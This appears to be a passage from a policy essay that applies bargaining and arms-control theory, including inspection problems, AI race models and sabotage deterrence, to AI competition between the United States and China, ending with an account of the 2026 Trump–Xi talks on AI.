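A leader with a 90 percent chance of winning expects 67 from racing, and the follower expects 3. Together that is 70, and they could have 100 from an agreement, so they have 30 to bargain over. The leader might end up with anything from 67 to 97.

| Leader's chance of winning | Chance of disaster | Leader expects from racing | Follower expects from racing | Would the leader accept 50? |
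|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 20% | 35 | 35 | Yes |
| 65% | 20% | 47 | 23 | Yes |
| 75% | 20% | 55 | 15 | No |
| 90% | 20% | 67 | 3 | No |
| 90% | 50% | 40 | 0 | Yes |

With a 20 percent chance of disaster, the two countries gain a combined 30 by agreeing, whether their chances of winning are even or 90 to 10. A lead changes what each country gets but not their combined gain, so in this simple model it does not prevent a deal. It can prevent a deal on equal terms, because the leader will accept those only if its chance of winning is below about 69 percent.

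Sometimes rivals can agree only on equal terms. Fearon thinks that they can usually reach a compromise, by paying each other or by linking one dispute to another, and that domestic politics is often the obstacle when they can't. In 1870 France and Prussia went to war after a dispute over which prince would take the Spanish throne. The candidates could in principle have taken turns, but presumably nobody suggested it. Similarly, in arms control, Soviet negotiators would accept only equal numbers of missile defence sites, and the US Senate demanded equal force levels after SALT I. If politics rules out every unequal deal, agreement requires rough parity.

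But if the lead is so large that the follower has less than about a 6 percent chance of winning, the follower would expect racing to leave it worse off and might give up. The leader would then have a decisive lead and would not need an agreement. The American monopoly of 1946 did not have this effect, because Stalin thought a bomb was well worth building.

The shared danger matters as much as the lead. If the chance of disaster rises to 50 percent, the leader with a 90 percent chance of winning expects only 40 from racing and would rather take half. If the chance is 45 percent, even a leader certain to beat its rival would gain no more by racing than by taking half.

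But the leader has to believe in the danger. Evidence that frightens only the follower makes the follower willing to accept less, but it doesn't lower the leader's demands. The Cuban missile crisis frightened both Kennedy and Khrushchev, which helps explain why they could sign a test ban with the same rules for both countries despite the American lead. The test ban is only a modest example, because it put little of that lead at stake. In the 1940s, by contrast, few American policymakers feared an arms race.

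### When each side expects to do well

So far the two countries have agreed about the odds. Now suppose they disagree. The leader expects to keep its 90 percent chance, so it wants at least 67. The follower expects to catch up and have an even chance, so it wants at least 35. Together they want 102, but there is only 100 to divide, so they will race, even though a deal based on either forecast would leave both better off.

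The deal would be possible if the follower were slightly less optimistic. If it put its chance of winning at 45 percent, it would settle for 31, and the two demands would add up to 98, less than the 100 available. Equal rivals can also fail to agree. If each thinks it has a 70 percent chance of winning, each wants 51, and the demands add up to 102. But a lead that might disappear gives the two sides more to disagree about, because they also have to forecast how quickly the follower will improve.

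The two sides could share what they know about their relative strength, but Fearon argues that this often fails because each side has private information and a reason to misrepresent it. A follower that wants better terms will exaggerate its progress, so the leader will discount its claims. In 1904 Russian leaders were almost certain they could beat Japan, while the Japanese chief of staff put his country's chances at fifty-fifty if it attacked at once. Japan had better intelligence about Russian forces and knew how much its own army had improved. It could not just announce this, because the Russians would not have believed it, and explaining its plan of attack would have spoiled the plan.

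Secrecy had a similar effect in 1946. Stalin hid his bomb programme, and the United States hid how few bombs it had. But honest misjudgement may have mattered more. General Groves expected a long monopoly while Bush and Conant expected a short one, and all three had access to much the same American secrets. Fearon suspected that such errors might matter more than private information. If private information were the main problem, he reasoned, leaders would lower their estimate of their own chances of winning when an opponent stood firm, but he knew of no clear case of a leader doing so.

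Differing forecasts also explain the Soviet refusal of 1964, even if Moscow did not care about equality for its own sake. The Soviet Union expected to build many more missiles, so terms based on the existing balance looked bad. By 1968 the Soviet Union still had fewer ICBM launchers than the United States, but American officials also expected it to catch up, and that June Moscow agreed to talk.

By the same reasoning, China's position differs from that of Japan in 1922 and Gorbachev in 1991. They expected to do worse if they kept racing, while China has good reason to expect better terms later.

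### Promises about the future

Even rivals who agree on each side's odds of winning a war may be unable to trust each other to keep a bargain. Fearon calls this a commitment problem. Both sides would prefer a bargain to fighting, but at least one would later have a reason to break it.

Suppose two equal rivals agree to stop racing and split a prize worth 100 equally in a few years. During the pause, one of them makes advances that the agreement allows, which would give it a 90 percent chance of winning if the race resumed. It can now expect 67 from racing, so it will demand at least that much. That leaves the other country at most 33, less than the 35 it could have expected from racing at the start. A country that foresees this will refuse the pause, even if it believes its rival means well today.

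In Fearon's account, a declining power may start a war because it fears the peace terms it will have to accept once its rival is stronger, even if it doesn't expect an attack. War becomes more attractive as the expected loss of power grows and less attractive as the cost of fighting rises. Americans who wanted to threaten the Soviet Union before it had a bomb reasoned in roughly this way.

The Baruch Plan had its own commitment problem, because the United States would have needed Soviet consent less by the time it was due to disarm. Reagan's offer to share missile defences had the same problem. In 2002 the United States did leave an agreement, the ABM Treaty, after the balance of power had shifted.

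#### Giving the weaker side something to hold

A leader can make its promise more believable by giving up some of the strength it would need to break that promise. Fearon points out that European states sometimes let rivals match their territorial gains, which reduced the rivals' incentive to attack. The Acheson–Lilienthal Report similarly proposed spreading atomic plants among several countries. Hughes's offer to scrap warships was also fairly credible, because a scrapped battleship takes years to replace.

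Money is less useful. Stafford and Trager (2022), in *The IAEA Solution*, consider a leader that pays its rival to stay out of a technology race. Once the rival has fallen far behind, it can no longer threaten to resume racing, so the leader has no reason to keep paying. The rival can foresee this and will refuse the deal. If the leader instead pays everything in advance, the rival can take the money and keep racing.

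Stafford and Trager propose that the leader share some of its discoveries instead. This keeps the follower close enough to resume the race if the leader stops sharing, so each side keeps a reason to comply. In their model, two countries accumulate knowledge at an unpredictable rate, and whichever first develops "transformative" AI gains a large advantage. New technologies may harm both along the way. When the rewards for winning are high, the two can avoid a race only if the gap is neither too large nor too small. A follower that is too far behind cannot force the leader to share, while one that has nearly caught up probably has too good a chance of winning to stop racing.

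Stafford and Trager examine the precedent of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which promised civilian nuclear technology to countries that gave up the bomb. They note that about 40 countries could build nuclear weapons and only nine have done so. But this is not strong evidence about a race between two leading powers, because most members of the treaty were never close to building a bomb. Civilian help can also spread knowledge useful for weapons, as critics of the treaty have complained. The same objection applies to sharing AI discoveries, which might bring the follower closer to the systems the deal was supposed to prevent.

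### What inspectors learn

Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, ask why countries do not use inspectors to solve the problem of cheating. States spent about $2.7 trillion on their militaries in 2016, or 2.2 percent of world output, and no agreement limited most of this spending. They argue that a wish for superiority does not fully explain the lack of limits, because a country that wants to stay ahead should still prefer to do so cheaply.

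Fear of cheating is not a full explanation either. Suppose inspectors could detect all cheating and would learn nothing else. If one country broke the agreement, its rival would know at once and could respond just as it would have without an agreement, so signing would not leave the rival worse off, even if the cheater could build a decisive weapon quickly. In Coe and Vaynman's model, such a deal is always possible, however tempting cheating is.

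Inspectors learn more than whether the other side is complying. Those who visit a missile base to look for banned missiles also learn how to attack the base. An inspection system must therefore reveal enough to deter cheating, but not so much that the inspecting side would rather break the agreement and use what it has learned.

These requirements can conflict. Suppose, using the numbers from the race, that two equal rivals have agreed to take 50 each. A country that cheats without getting caught has a 90 percent chance of winning, which is worth 67. If its rival catches it, they race at even odds, which is worth 35. Inspectors then need at least a 53 percent chance of catching it to make cheating unattractive. But the inspecting country will break the deal if what it learns raises its own chance of winning above 69 percent. If inspections good enough to deter cheating reveal that much, no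 level of inspection will work. Offering the inspecting country more than 50 would make it less likely to break the deal, but the other country would get less and so have more reason to cheat.

Whether a country cheats also depends on how much it would gain. If undetected cheating raised its chance of winning only from 50 to 60 percent, racing would be worth 43 to it, less than the 50 it already has, so it would not cheat even if nobody were watching. Coe and Vaynman similarly point out that a limit of 100 nuclear weapons needs less monitoring than a complete ban, because a few hidden bombs matter much more when the other side has none. This fits the change in American views on cheating between the Baruch Plan, which aimed at zero nuclear weapons, and Oppenheimer's panel of 1952.

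#### Evidence from Iraq and the interwar years

Coe and Vaynman divide agreements into those that countries can monitor from outside, using spies or satellites, and those that require the monitored country to cooperate. They expect no agreement when outside monitoring is too weak and cooperation is too dangerous.

Iraq after the 1991 Gulf War is one of their cases. Iraq had suspended its weapons of mass destruction programmes by 1996 but kept obstructing inspectors. The office that had hidden the weapons also protected Saddam Hussein, and the CIA had infiltrated earlier inspection teams while trying to help overthrow him. Inspections of his palaces might have reassured Washington, but they would also have helped anyone planning to kill him. American officials took his resistance as a sign that he was hiding weapons.

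Their account of the interwar years explains why the naval powers limited battleships but the great powers could not agree to limit armies or aircraft. Outsiders could watch a shipyard, but a factory that made civilian aircraft could switch to bombers, so limits on air forces would have required inspectors. Britain refused to admit them, partly because they might have discovered how small its stocks of war material had become. A minister worried about revealing the "bareness of the cupboard", which would have made Britain's promise to defend France less convincing.

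#### Evidence from the Cold War

American and Soviet officials both understood the problem. A 1951 CIA report warned that more thorough inspections would make it harder for the Soviet Union to hide weapons but would also reveal more American secrets. Coe and Vaynman report in their online appendix that American officials privately decided in 1964 that they did not want Soviet inspectors in American missile factories, even though the United States was publicly proposing inspections to verify the freeze.

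They argue that the freeze failed and SALT I succeeded because satellites had improved in the meantime, but they acknowledge in a footnote that the freeze would also have left the Soviet Union behind. They also mention in the appendix that Moscow itself proposed inspecting declared missiles and the factories that made them at one stage of the freeze talks. If that offer was serious, Soviet objections to inspection were less absolute than they looked, and the unequal terms probably mattered more.

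The two rounds of talks on medium-range missiles are a better test, because the overall nuclear balance changed little between them. In the first round, from 1980 to 1983, the United States demanded inspections anywhere at any time. American officials later realised that Soviet inspectors would have the same right, and critics called the demand the "Fruit Loops" proposal because it might have let those inspectors into a cereal factory. One Soviet plant posed a particular difficulty because it made both the SS-20, which the treaty would ban, and the permitted SS-25, and the two missiles had identical first stages.

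American engineers designed a scanner for the factory gate that could measure a missile's second stage without anyone opening the canister. Inspectors could use it to distinguish the two missiles while learning little else. Soviet political leaders had also come to believe that their generals feared embarrassment more than losing military secrets. Both countries accepted inspections in 1987. Gorbachev had come to power in 1985, however, which makes it harder to tell how much these other changes mattered.

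Coe and Vaynman say that the three groups of arms races they study account for almost 40 percent of the world's military spending in the past two centuries. The problem therefore arose in some very expensive rivalries, but we can't tell from this figure how much of the spending better inspections could have prevented.

The balance of power can still affect how dangerous inspection is. An American government paper from 1963 concluded that the Soviet Union's main worry was that inspectors would locate its missiles and make them easier to attack. A country with a second-strike capability can reveal more with less risk, even if it has fewer weapons than its rival.

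### Colluding against newcomers

In an earlier paper, *Collusion and the Nuclear Nonproliferation Regime*, Coe and Vaynman (2015) explain how rivals can cooperate to impose a limit on other countries. The Non-Proliferation Treaty is commonly seen either as a cartel that forces other countries to do without the bomb or as a bargain that most countries accept voluntarily. They argue that the treaty needed both coercion and voluntary acceptance. Some countries would comply only if the superpowers jointly pressured them, but this was practical only because most countries would comply without pressure.

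The United States and the Soviet Union had learned from experience that an ally with its own bomb can disrupt an alliance, as France and China did. Coe and Vaynman find evidence of collusion between the superpowers in the negotiations over the Non-Proliferation Treaty and in how they reacted when countries refused to join or broke the rules. They also conclude that the treaty substantially reduced the spread of nuclear weapons, a larger effect than earlier studies had found.

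Cameron (2020) goes further in *What History Can Teach*, treating much of Cold War arms control as an effort to contain challenges to American and Soviet dominance. This explanation fits the Non-Proliferation Treaty and probably the test ban, but fits the ABM Treaty less well because the main threat to each superpower's retaliatory force was the other superpower.

Collusion requires both leading powers to be far enough ahead of everyone else to lose something when a new country catches up, but they need not be equal. Such an agreement does not by itself slow the race between the two leaders.

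### Models of AI races

Several researchers have built mathematical models of countries or companies racing to develop AI. Most are about how much risk the competitors take rather than whether they can reach an agreement. The models are still useful for understanding bargaining, because the shared danger affects what each side will accept.

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race between teams to build AI. Each team has a level of capability and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety, and the team with the highest score always builds AI first. If the winner chose a safety level of 0.7, there is a 30 percent chance of disaster. Enmity between the teams ranges from 0, if they do not care who wins, to 1, if they consider a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

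When every team knows how capable the others are, the leader's safety level equals its lead divided by the level of enmity, up to a maximum of 1. At full enmity, a lead of 0.2 gives an 80 percent chance of disaster, and a lead of 0.9 gives a 10 percent chance. A leader that is far ahead can be careful because its closest rival would have to take too much risk to overtake it.

Knowing more about rivals makes the race more dangerous in many versions of this model. For two teams at full enmity, with capabilities anywhere between 0 and 2, the formulas of Armstrong and colleagues give no risk of disaster if the teams do not know even their own capabilities. The risk is about 33 percent if each team knows only its own capability, and about 42 percent if each also knows its rival's. With five teams that all know one another's capabilities as well as their own, it is about 67 percent. At low enmity,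 it may be safer for teams to know one another's capabilities than only their own.

Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2024), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, reach a more favourable conclusion about openness. States that learn about their rivals may compete less if they find they are far apart, or cut safety drastically if they find they are nearly level. In their model, public information is usually less dangerous than private information, except in a very decisive race, where a small advantage in performance greatly increases the chance of victory. That exception probably explains much of the difference from Armstrong and colleagues, who assume that the highest score always wins, however small the margin.

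Information can make an arms race worse, as when news of the first Soviet atomic test led Truman to approve the hydrogen bomb within five months. Satellites later gave the United States and the Soviet Union better information without causing a similar rush, perhaps because a few more missiles would no longer have given either side a decisive advantage.

*Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) models a race over time between two countries, each of which can deploy a risky technology now or wait until it understands the technology better. If the countries are only moderately hostile, or the follower is far behind, the follower holds back and the shared risk is lower than in a close race. But a hostile follower that is fairly close may take dangerous shortcuts because it has no other way to win. In that case, the risk falls if the follower catches up. The paper compares this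 to a runner who is unlikely to cheat when level with the leader or hopelessly behind, but may cut a corner when losing by a small distance. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) supports a similar conclusion.

Khrushchev's decision to put missiles in Cuba fits this pattern. The Soviet Union had less reason to try anything similar once it had hundreds of missiles at home that could reach the United States.

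Stafford, Trager and Dafoe also find that making a technology safer can increase the total risk, because it encourages countries to deploy more dangerous versions. All three models assume that each competitor acts as a single decision-maker and that finishing first brings a large prize. If AI capabilities spread quickly, or if the leader gains only a modest advantage, competitors will have less reason to race and to cut corners.

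These models suggest that parity may help an agreement by making a race more frightening. Suppose a leader has a 90 percent chance of winning and is far enough ahead to be careful, so the chance of disaster is only 5 percent. It expects about 80 from racing, and the two countries together have only 15 to gain from a deal. If they are level and the chance of disaster is 50 percent, each expects 20, and together they have 60 to gain. Stafford, Trager and Dafoe argue, though, that the most dangerous moment may come when a hostile follower is still slightly behind. If so, an agreement would be worth most before the two sides were equal.

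## AI proposals and US–China talks, 2024–2026

China's leading AI models are close behind America's. In some race models, a hostile follower in that position has the most reason to cut corners. Among people who want an agreement to limit frontier AI, some would have the United States lengthen its lead before negotiating, while others would first make the two countries more equal, or at least equally vulnerable. Trump and Xi met three times in 2026, and their governments agreed to keep talking about AI.

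### How far ahead is the United States?

Epoch AI, a research group that measures AI progress, estimated in January 2026 that Chinese models had trailed the best American ones by an average of seven months since 2023. The gap had ranged from four to fourteen months.

How much a seven-month gap matters depends on how fast models are improving. If the longest job a model can finish doubles every seven months, a country seven months behind has models that can finish jobs half as long as its rival's models can. If it doubles every four months, the figure is about 30 percent. The estimate also covers only released models, so the true gap is wider if American companies hold back their best systems for longer than Chinese companies do.

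The two countries disagree about how China has stayed so close. Distillation means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. The Next Web reported that in September 2026 three American security agencies accused six Chinese companies of doing this on an industrial scale. One American official told Reuters that distillation was the main reason the gap had narrowed, while two people familiar with the Chinese developers called it one factor among several. If the official is right, China can follow the United States closely but will find it hard to overtake, because it needs American models to copy. An American slowdown would then slow China too, and the United States would lose less of its lead than people fear.

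The gap in chips is probably larger. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that Chinese chipmakers are "probably many years behind" (Reuters, carried in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026), though he was defending his government's policy and had reason to make the Chinese chip industry sound weak. The best chip that Chinese companies may buy with an American licence is the H200, from Nvidia's second tier, and Bessent said they had ordered few. On 16 November 2026 the Commerce Department tightened the rules again. The new limits also covered overseas data centres, where Chinese companies can rent computing power they are not allowed to buy.

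By the standards used for nuclear weapons, the United States' seven-month lead is superiority. It is not a monopoly, because Chinese companies also build capable models. It would count as rough parity only if seven months were too short to use, and neither government talks as if it were. Trump said in September that the United States was leading "by a lot". According to Asia Times (2026), however, Chinese state media and commentators said in July that Washington had asked for AI talks because it feared that Beijing was gaining the upper hand. They pointed to the AI partnerships China had just formed with 28 countries.

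### Lead first, then negotiate

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the best-known case for getting ahead before negotiating in *Situational Awareness*, an essay published in June 2024. He expected AI systems to take over AI research and improve so quickly that a lead of months could become overwhelming military power, perhaps enough to defeat a nuclear deterrent. He thought no treaty would be stable while the race was close, because either side could break out of it and win. He argued that the United States should offer China a deal once it was clear that the United States would win. Washington would promise not to interfere in China's affairs and would share the peaceful benefits of superintelligence, and in return China would give up its own attempt to build it and accept safety rules.

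This reverses the parity argument. Morriss thought rivals would sign serious agreements only when they were roughly equal, but Aschenbrenner thinks that is when an agreement is most likely to collapse.

His plan requires the American lead to grow rather than fade. Chinese leaders must also be able to see that they have lost while a deal would still be useful. The hardest condition is that they must believe the United States will keep its word afterwards. In the illustrative race for a prize of 100, with a 20 percent chance of disaster, a follower with only a 5 percent chance of winning expects to lose 1 by racing, so it should accept almost any offer. But if it stops racing in exchange for a promised 20, it has no way to make the leader keep its promise. China would be relying on American goodwill, as the Soviet Union would have been under the Baruch Plan.

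Aschenbrenner could answer that a beaten rival has no better choice than to accept poor terms. Gorbachev signed START I on poor terms because he expected to fall further behind. But Gorbachev kept thousands of warheads, which would have protected him if Washington had later demanded more. If superintelligence could defeat a nuclear deterrent, as Aschenbrenner suggests, China would have no such protection.

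Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, proposed something similar in his October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*. A coalition of democracies would secure its chip supply, build powerful AI quickly and keep chips and chipmaking equipment from its adversaries. It would use AI to gain military superiority, and it would offer a share of AI's benefits to countries that supported it. As the coalition grew, its opponents would find it better to join than to compete. The offer resembles the Non-Proliferation Treaty's promise of civilian nuclear technology. But most countries that accepted that promise were never close to building a bomb, while China is already building frontier AI.

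In January 2026, in *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei put more weight on the domestic benefits of a lead. He argued that denying chips to autocracies could slow them for a few years, and that democracies could use the time to build powerful AI more carefully. This would not require an agreement with China, only that the side in the lead be willing to slow down. The argument matches the race model of Armstrong and colleagues, in which a team that is far ahead can take precautions and still win. Amodei's company competes with the Chinese developers that chip controls hold back, although that does not make his argument wrong.

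The main difficulty is the size of the lead. Aschenbrenner himself thought a lead of a year or two was very different from a lead of a month or two. After four years of American chip controls, the lead is seven months, which falls in between. A country that intends to use its lead for safety also has to do so while its own companies compete with each other. If the best American company is two months ahead of the next one, it may feel it has two months to spare rather than seven.

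On 14 May 2026, during Trump's visit to Beijing, Bessent told CNBC that keeping the US lead in AI was of the utmost importance and that China wanted to discuss guardrails because of that lead. Lawder reported for Reuters that Bessent did not think the two countries would be discussing AI if China were ahead. Bessent expected the United States to write its own practices and values into the rules and then spread them around the world.

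### Equal vulnerability

Center for AI Safety director Dan Hendrycks, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, offered a different theory in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025). They argue that a major power would sabotage a rival's AI project rather than let the rival build AI that could dominate it. It might begin with spying and covert hacking, then move to open cyberattacks on data centres or their power supply, and bomb them as a last resort. They call the result Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, by analogy with mutual assured destruction. Because each side can stop the other, neither should expect to gain from racing for dominance.

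For deterrence through sabotage to work, the two countries must be roughly equally vulnerable, but they do not need equal AI. A country that is behind can still wreck a rival's data centre, just as the Soviet Union could deter the United States with fewer warheads.

A credible threat of sabotage could also make an agreement on equal terms possible. In the illustrative race, a leader with a 90 percent chance of winning has an expected payoff of 67 and will refuse an offer of 50, half the prize. Suppose its rival can attempt sabotage that, if successful, gives each side an even chance of winning. If the sabotage has a 30 percent chance of success, the leader's chance of winning falls to 78 percent and its expected payoff to 57, so it still refuses. If the sabotage has a 60 percent chance of success, the leader's chance of winning falls to 66 percent and its expected payoff to 48, so it does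 better to accept the offer.

The threat therefore has to be quite reliable, and there are good reasons to doubt that it would be. A government can hide a training run among ordinary computing work or spread it over many sites. Sabotage can destroy chips but not what the researchers have learned. A country that threatens nuclear retaliation can wait until missiles have been launched, but a saboteur has to act earlier, judging how close its rival is and whether a half-built system is dangerous enough to justify attacking a nuclear power. It may start a war over a false alarm if its threshold is too low, or act too late if the threshold is too high. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang want governments to make their thresholds clear and suggest inspections to reduce false alarms. But inspectors who can confirm what a data centre is doing may also learn how to disable it, which is the problem Coe and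 Vaynman describe.

*AI 2040: Plan A*, published in July 2026, goes further and proposes letting other countries catch up. This fits the history of the missile freeze, which Moscow accepted only after it had caught up. If China is refusing to be locked into second place, terms that let it catch up would remove its objection. Two equal countries can also slow down in matching steps, which the United States and the Soviet Union could not do in 1946.

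The transition to equality is the difficult part, because the United States would give up its advantage before it got China's restraint. If the deal broke down, China would have gained several months without giving anything in return. The Baruch Plan had the same sequencing problem with the roles reversed. Letting a rival catch up also makes the race closer for a time, which is frightening and dangerous. Stafford, Trager and Dafoe find that risk can fall as a hostile follower draws level, so the danger might be temporary. Having limits and inspections working before the gap closed would help, but a follower that expects to draw level anyway would have less reason to accept them early.

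Domestic politics may be a bigger obstacle than any of this. Gorbachev did not believe Reagan's offer to share missile defences, and Congress might not have let Reagan honour it. A president who proposed letting China catch up in AI would face the same doubts from China and Congress.

### Racing for a decisive lead

Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman argue in *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) that a race for superintelligence is self-defeating. The case for racing assumes that the winner would get a decisive military advantage, but they reason that this would give the other side every reason to prevent it, by force if necessary. Racing would therefore raise the risk of a great-power war, of someone losing control of the AI, and of the winning government using it to undermine democracy at home.

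The illustrative race shows why the follower might fight. With a 10 percent chance of winning, it expects only 3 from racing. If it could restore even odds by attacking the leader's data centres, it would expect 15, which is the 35 that racing on even terms is worth minus the 20 it would lose by attacking. An attack may therefore be the best choice left for a country about to lose, though it would be a terrible one for a country that is already level. The leader could prevent the attack by promising the follower more than 15, but only if the follower believed the promise.

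Katzke and Futerman also say that the two countries face a trust dilemma, in which each side prefers to cooperate if it is confident that the other will, rather than a prisoner's dilemma, in which each does better by cheating whatever the other does. Which one applies to AI depends on how dangerous the technology is. Suppose two countries agree to stop and split the prize, but one could cheat and be certain of winning. With a 20 percent chance of disaster, cheating is worth 75 to it, compared with 50 for keeping the agreement. With a 50 percent chance, cheating is worth only 45. A government that put the risk at 50 percent would want to stop and would need only good verification, while one that put it at 20 percent would have to fear getting caught to keep the agreement.

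A critic can challenge the first step of the argument by saying that China may not believe an American lead of a few months will be decisive, and would then have no reason to start a war over it. This objection has some historical support, since no American president used force to stop the Soviet bomb, even though the Soviet Union could not yet strike back with atomic weapons. Governments often tolerate dangers that, in theory, they should fight to prevent. But a critic who thinks a lead will not be decisive also gives up the main reason for racing to get one. Katzke and Futerman need only show that believing a lead is worth racing for goes with believing it would give China a reason for war.

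### Would China cheat?

Writers at the National Institute for Public Policy, an American think tank that generally favours strong nuclear forces, argue that China seeks limits on AI in order to cheat on them. In their view, an agreement would bind the United States, where the press or employees could expose violations, while China continued the restricted work in secret.

The Soviet biological weapons programme, which Moscow expanded after signing a ban that had no inspections, is the best historical support for this fear. Governments could violate an agreement to limit AI training in the same way if nobody could check compliance.

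But the risk of Chinese cheating doesn't rule out every agreement. Moscow cheated on the biological weapons ban because it could do so unseen, whereas under SALT I each country could count the other's silos. How much China could gain by cheating also depends on what the agreement allows and how far ahead the United States is. In 1952, Oppenheimer's panel thought that a country with a large arsenal could tolerate a few hidden bombs on the other side. Similarly, if the United States had better models and much better chips, it could tolerate some hidden training, unless a secret project could leap ahead within weeks. Anyone who thinks such a leap is possible has a strong case for demanding intrusive verification, but the United States would have to be subject to it too.

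A government's interest in limits is also weak evidence of its intentions. A country that is behind might propose limits to cheat, to catch up honestly, to embarrass its rival or because it is frightened, and its speeches would be much the same in each case. What a government agrees to when offered real terms is better evidence, but so far neither the United States nor China has publicly offered the other real terms.

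### Beijing, May 2026

Washington and Beijing held a first round of AI talks in 2024, but the effort lapsed. In November of that year, Joe Biden and Xi also agreed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Scholars at Fudan University in Shanghai describe the 2026 agenda as a restart. Citing Reuters, they add that the two countries' trade negotiators are now its main coordinators, whereas the first round ran through diplomatic and scientific channels. They therefore expected the talks to lean towards trade and export controls.

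The Beijing summit took place a few weeks after Anthropic restricted access to its Mythos model, which had exposed serious flaws in widely used software. Banks were making urgent repairs. Lawder reported that the two delegations were discussing guardrails and would set up a protocol of best practices to keep criminals, terrorists and other non-state groups from exploiting the most powerful models.

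The official results were more limited. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) on the summit lists 200 Boeing aircraft, at least $17 billion a year in farm purchases and renewed access for American beef, but does not mention AI. On 19 May, a few days after the summit, a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman said that the two leaders had agreed to hold an intergovernmental dialogue on AI, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). He did not mention a protocol. A forum of specialists convened by Stanford's DigiChina project, *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved*, called the promise of the new channels uncertain.

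Unequal rivals can agree on a goal like keeping dangerous models away from terrorists. The United States and the Soviet Union similarly worked together on the Non-Proliferation Treaty to stop nuclear weapons from spreading to more countries. But China's companies release many of their best models for anyone to download, and Beijing uses them to win friends abroad. A rule against releasing powerful models openly would therefore hurt China more than the United States, whose leading companies mostly keep theirs private. The superpowers had no comparable disagreement in the 1960s, because neither was sharing bomb designs to win allies.

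### Washington, September 2026

In July Reuters reported that the two governments would hold AI talks before Xi's visit to Washington. The Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026) notes that these would be the first under Trump. Shortly before the visit, Bessent met the Chinese vice premier, He Lifeng, at JPMorgan Chase's New York offices. The American side proposed a dialogue in which each country would notify the other of AI incidents affecting national security.

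At the same time, Trump was arguing against restraint. On 13 September he said that he worried about giving up America's edge over China and that winning would itself help deal with the risks, according to AsiaOne's *Trump downplays the need to check AI development* (2026). He conceded that some regulation was necessary but gave no details. Roytburg (2026), in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*, contrasted what his officials were discussing with what he was saying.

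After three days of meetings, the two governments announced on 26 September that they would hold a regular AI dialogue, with the next round in November, and set up a channel for reporting AI incidents. Both measures appear in Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) and in the American fact sheet. The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) reports that the White House said the leaders had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence", but Xinhua's announcement that day still called it artificial intelligence. The governments also promised to speed up work on military crisis communications. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) judged the summit to have produced no major breakthroughs, though analysts valued the working groups it had created.

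An incident channel could help if, for example, an American company's AI agent broke into a Chinese power company's network by mistake and Beijing wanted to know quickly whether it was under attack. The 1963 hotline served a similar purpose in military crises. But a government that reports an accident also reveals something about what its AI can do, and the country with the better AI has more to reveal. So the United States may be tempted to report late or vaguely, even though it proposed the channel.

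That same Saturday, a day after saying goodbye to Xi, Trump told reporters that the United States would not be "putting on brakes". He compared warnings about AI to other supposed hoaxes, such as global warming. Asked about working with China, he said, "When you're leading, you don't open it up to each other." Al Jazeera reported these remarks in *Trump rejects combining US-China AI efforts* (2026).

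### Shenzhen, November 2026

Trump and Xi met again on 19 November, for about an hour, during a summit of Pacific countries in Shenzhen. According to the official Chinese account, reproduced in Xiong's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi called for closer coordination on the security risks of AI and said that it must always remain under human control. Trump, by the same account, called for more cooperation on farm products, energy and super intelligence. At the summit, Trump opposed global rules that he said could constrain AI, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) also reports the disagreement.

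Bessent reported the most specific result the next day, when he told CNBC that the two presidents had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that involve AI. He then described the agreement more narrowly, saying that no major military operation should be launched without a human involved. The first rule would cover a single drone that picks its own target, while the second might allow thousands of such drones once a general had approved the operation.

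The Chinese account does not mention military decisions, although Xi's general point about human control is compatible with what Bessent said. Nine days after the meeting, Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, noted that neither government had explained how the arrangement would work. It would be difficult to verify in any case, because inspectors can see a missile, but a single software setting may determine whether a weapon requires a human decision.

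BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) goes further, saying that the leaders agreed to set up "minimum guardrails" for AI safety. The phrase does not appear in the Chinese account, and Bessent did not use it in the remarks Reuters reported. He did mention other safeguards alongside human involvement, so the phrase may loosely describe the same understanding, and treating it as a separate agreement would be unwise.

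| Summit | American account | Chinese account |
|---|---|---|
| Beijing, May | Fact sheet omits AI; Bessent describes a protocol against misuse by non-state groups | Dialogue between the two governments |
| Washington, September | Dialogue and incident channel | Dialogue and incident channel; AI must stay under human control |
| Shenzhen, November | Bessent describes human involvement in military decisions | Coordination on security risks; AI must stay under human control |

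### Why this is not yet arms control

Lonergan (2026), in *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*, argues that the September measures should count as confidence-building rather than arms control. The measures are voluntary steps to make each rival more transparent to the other and so reduce the chance of accidental escalation. They would not slow either country's AI development or change the balance between the two, and nobody would verify or enforce them.

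She wrote before the Shenzhen meeting, but the understanding Bessent described there does little to change her assessment. A binding rule that kept humans in charge of weapons would be a side limit, like the ban on nuclear weapons in orbit. This understanding is closer to a shared statement of principle, because it is unwritten, there are two versions of its scope, and there is no means of checking compliance.

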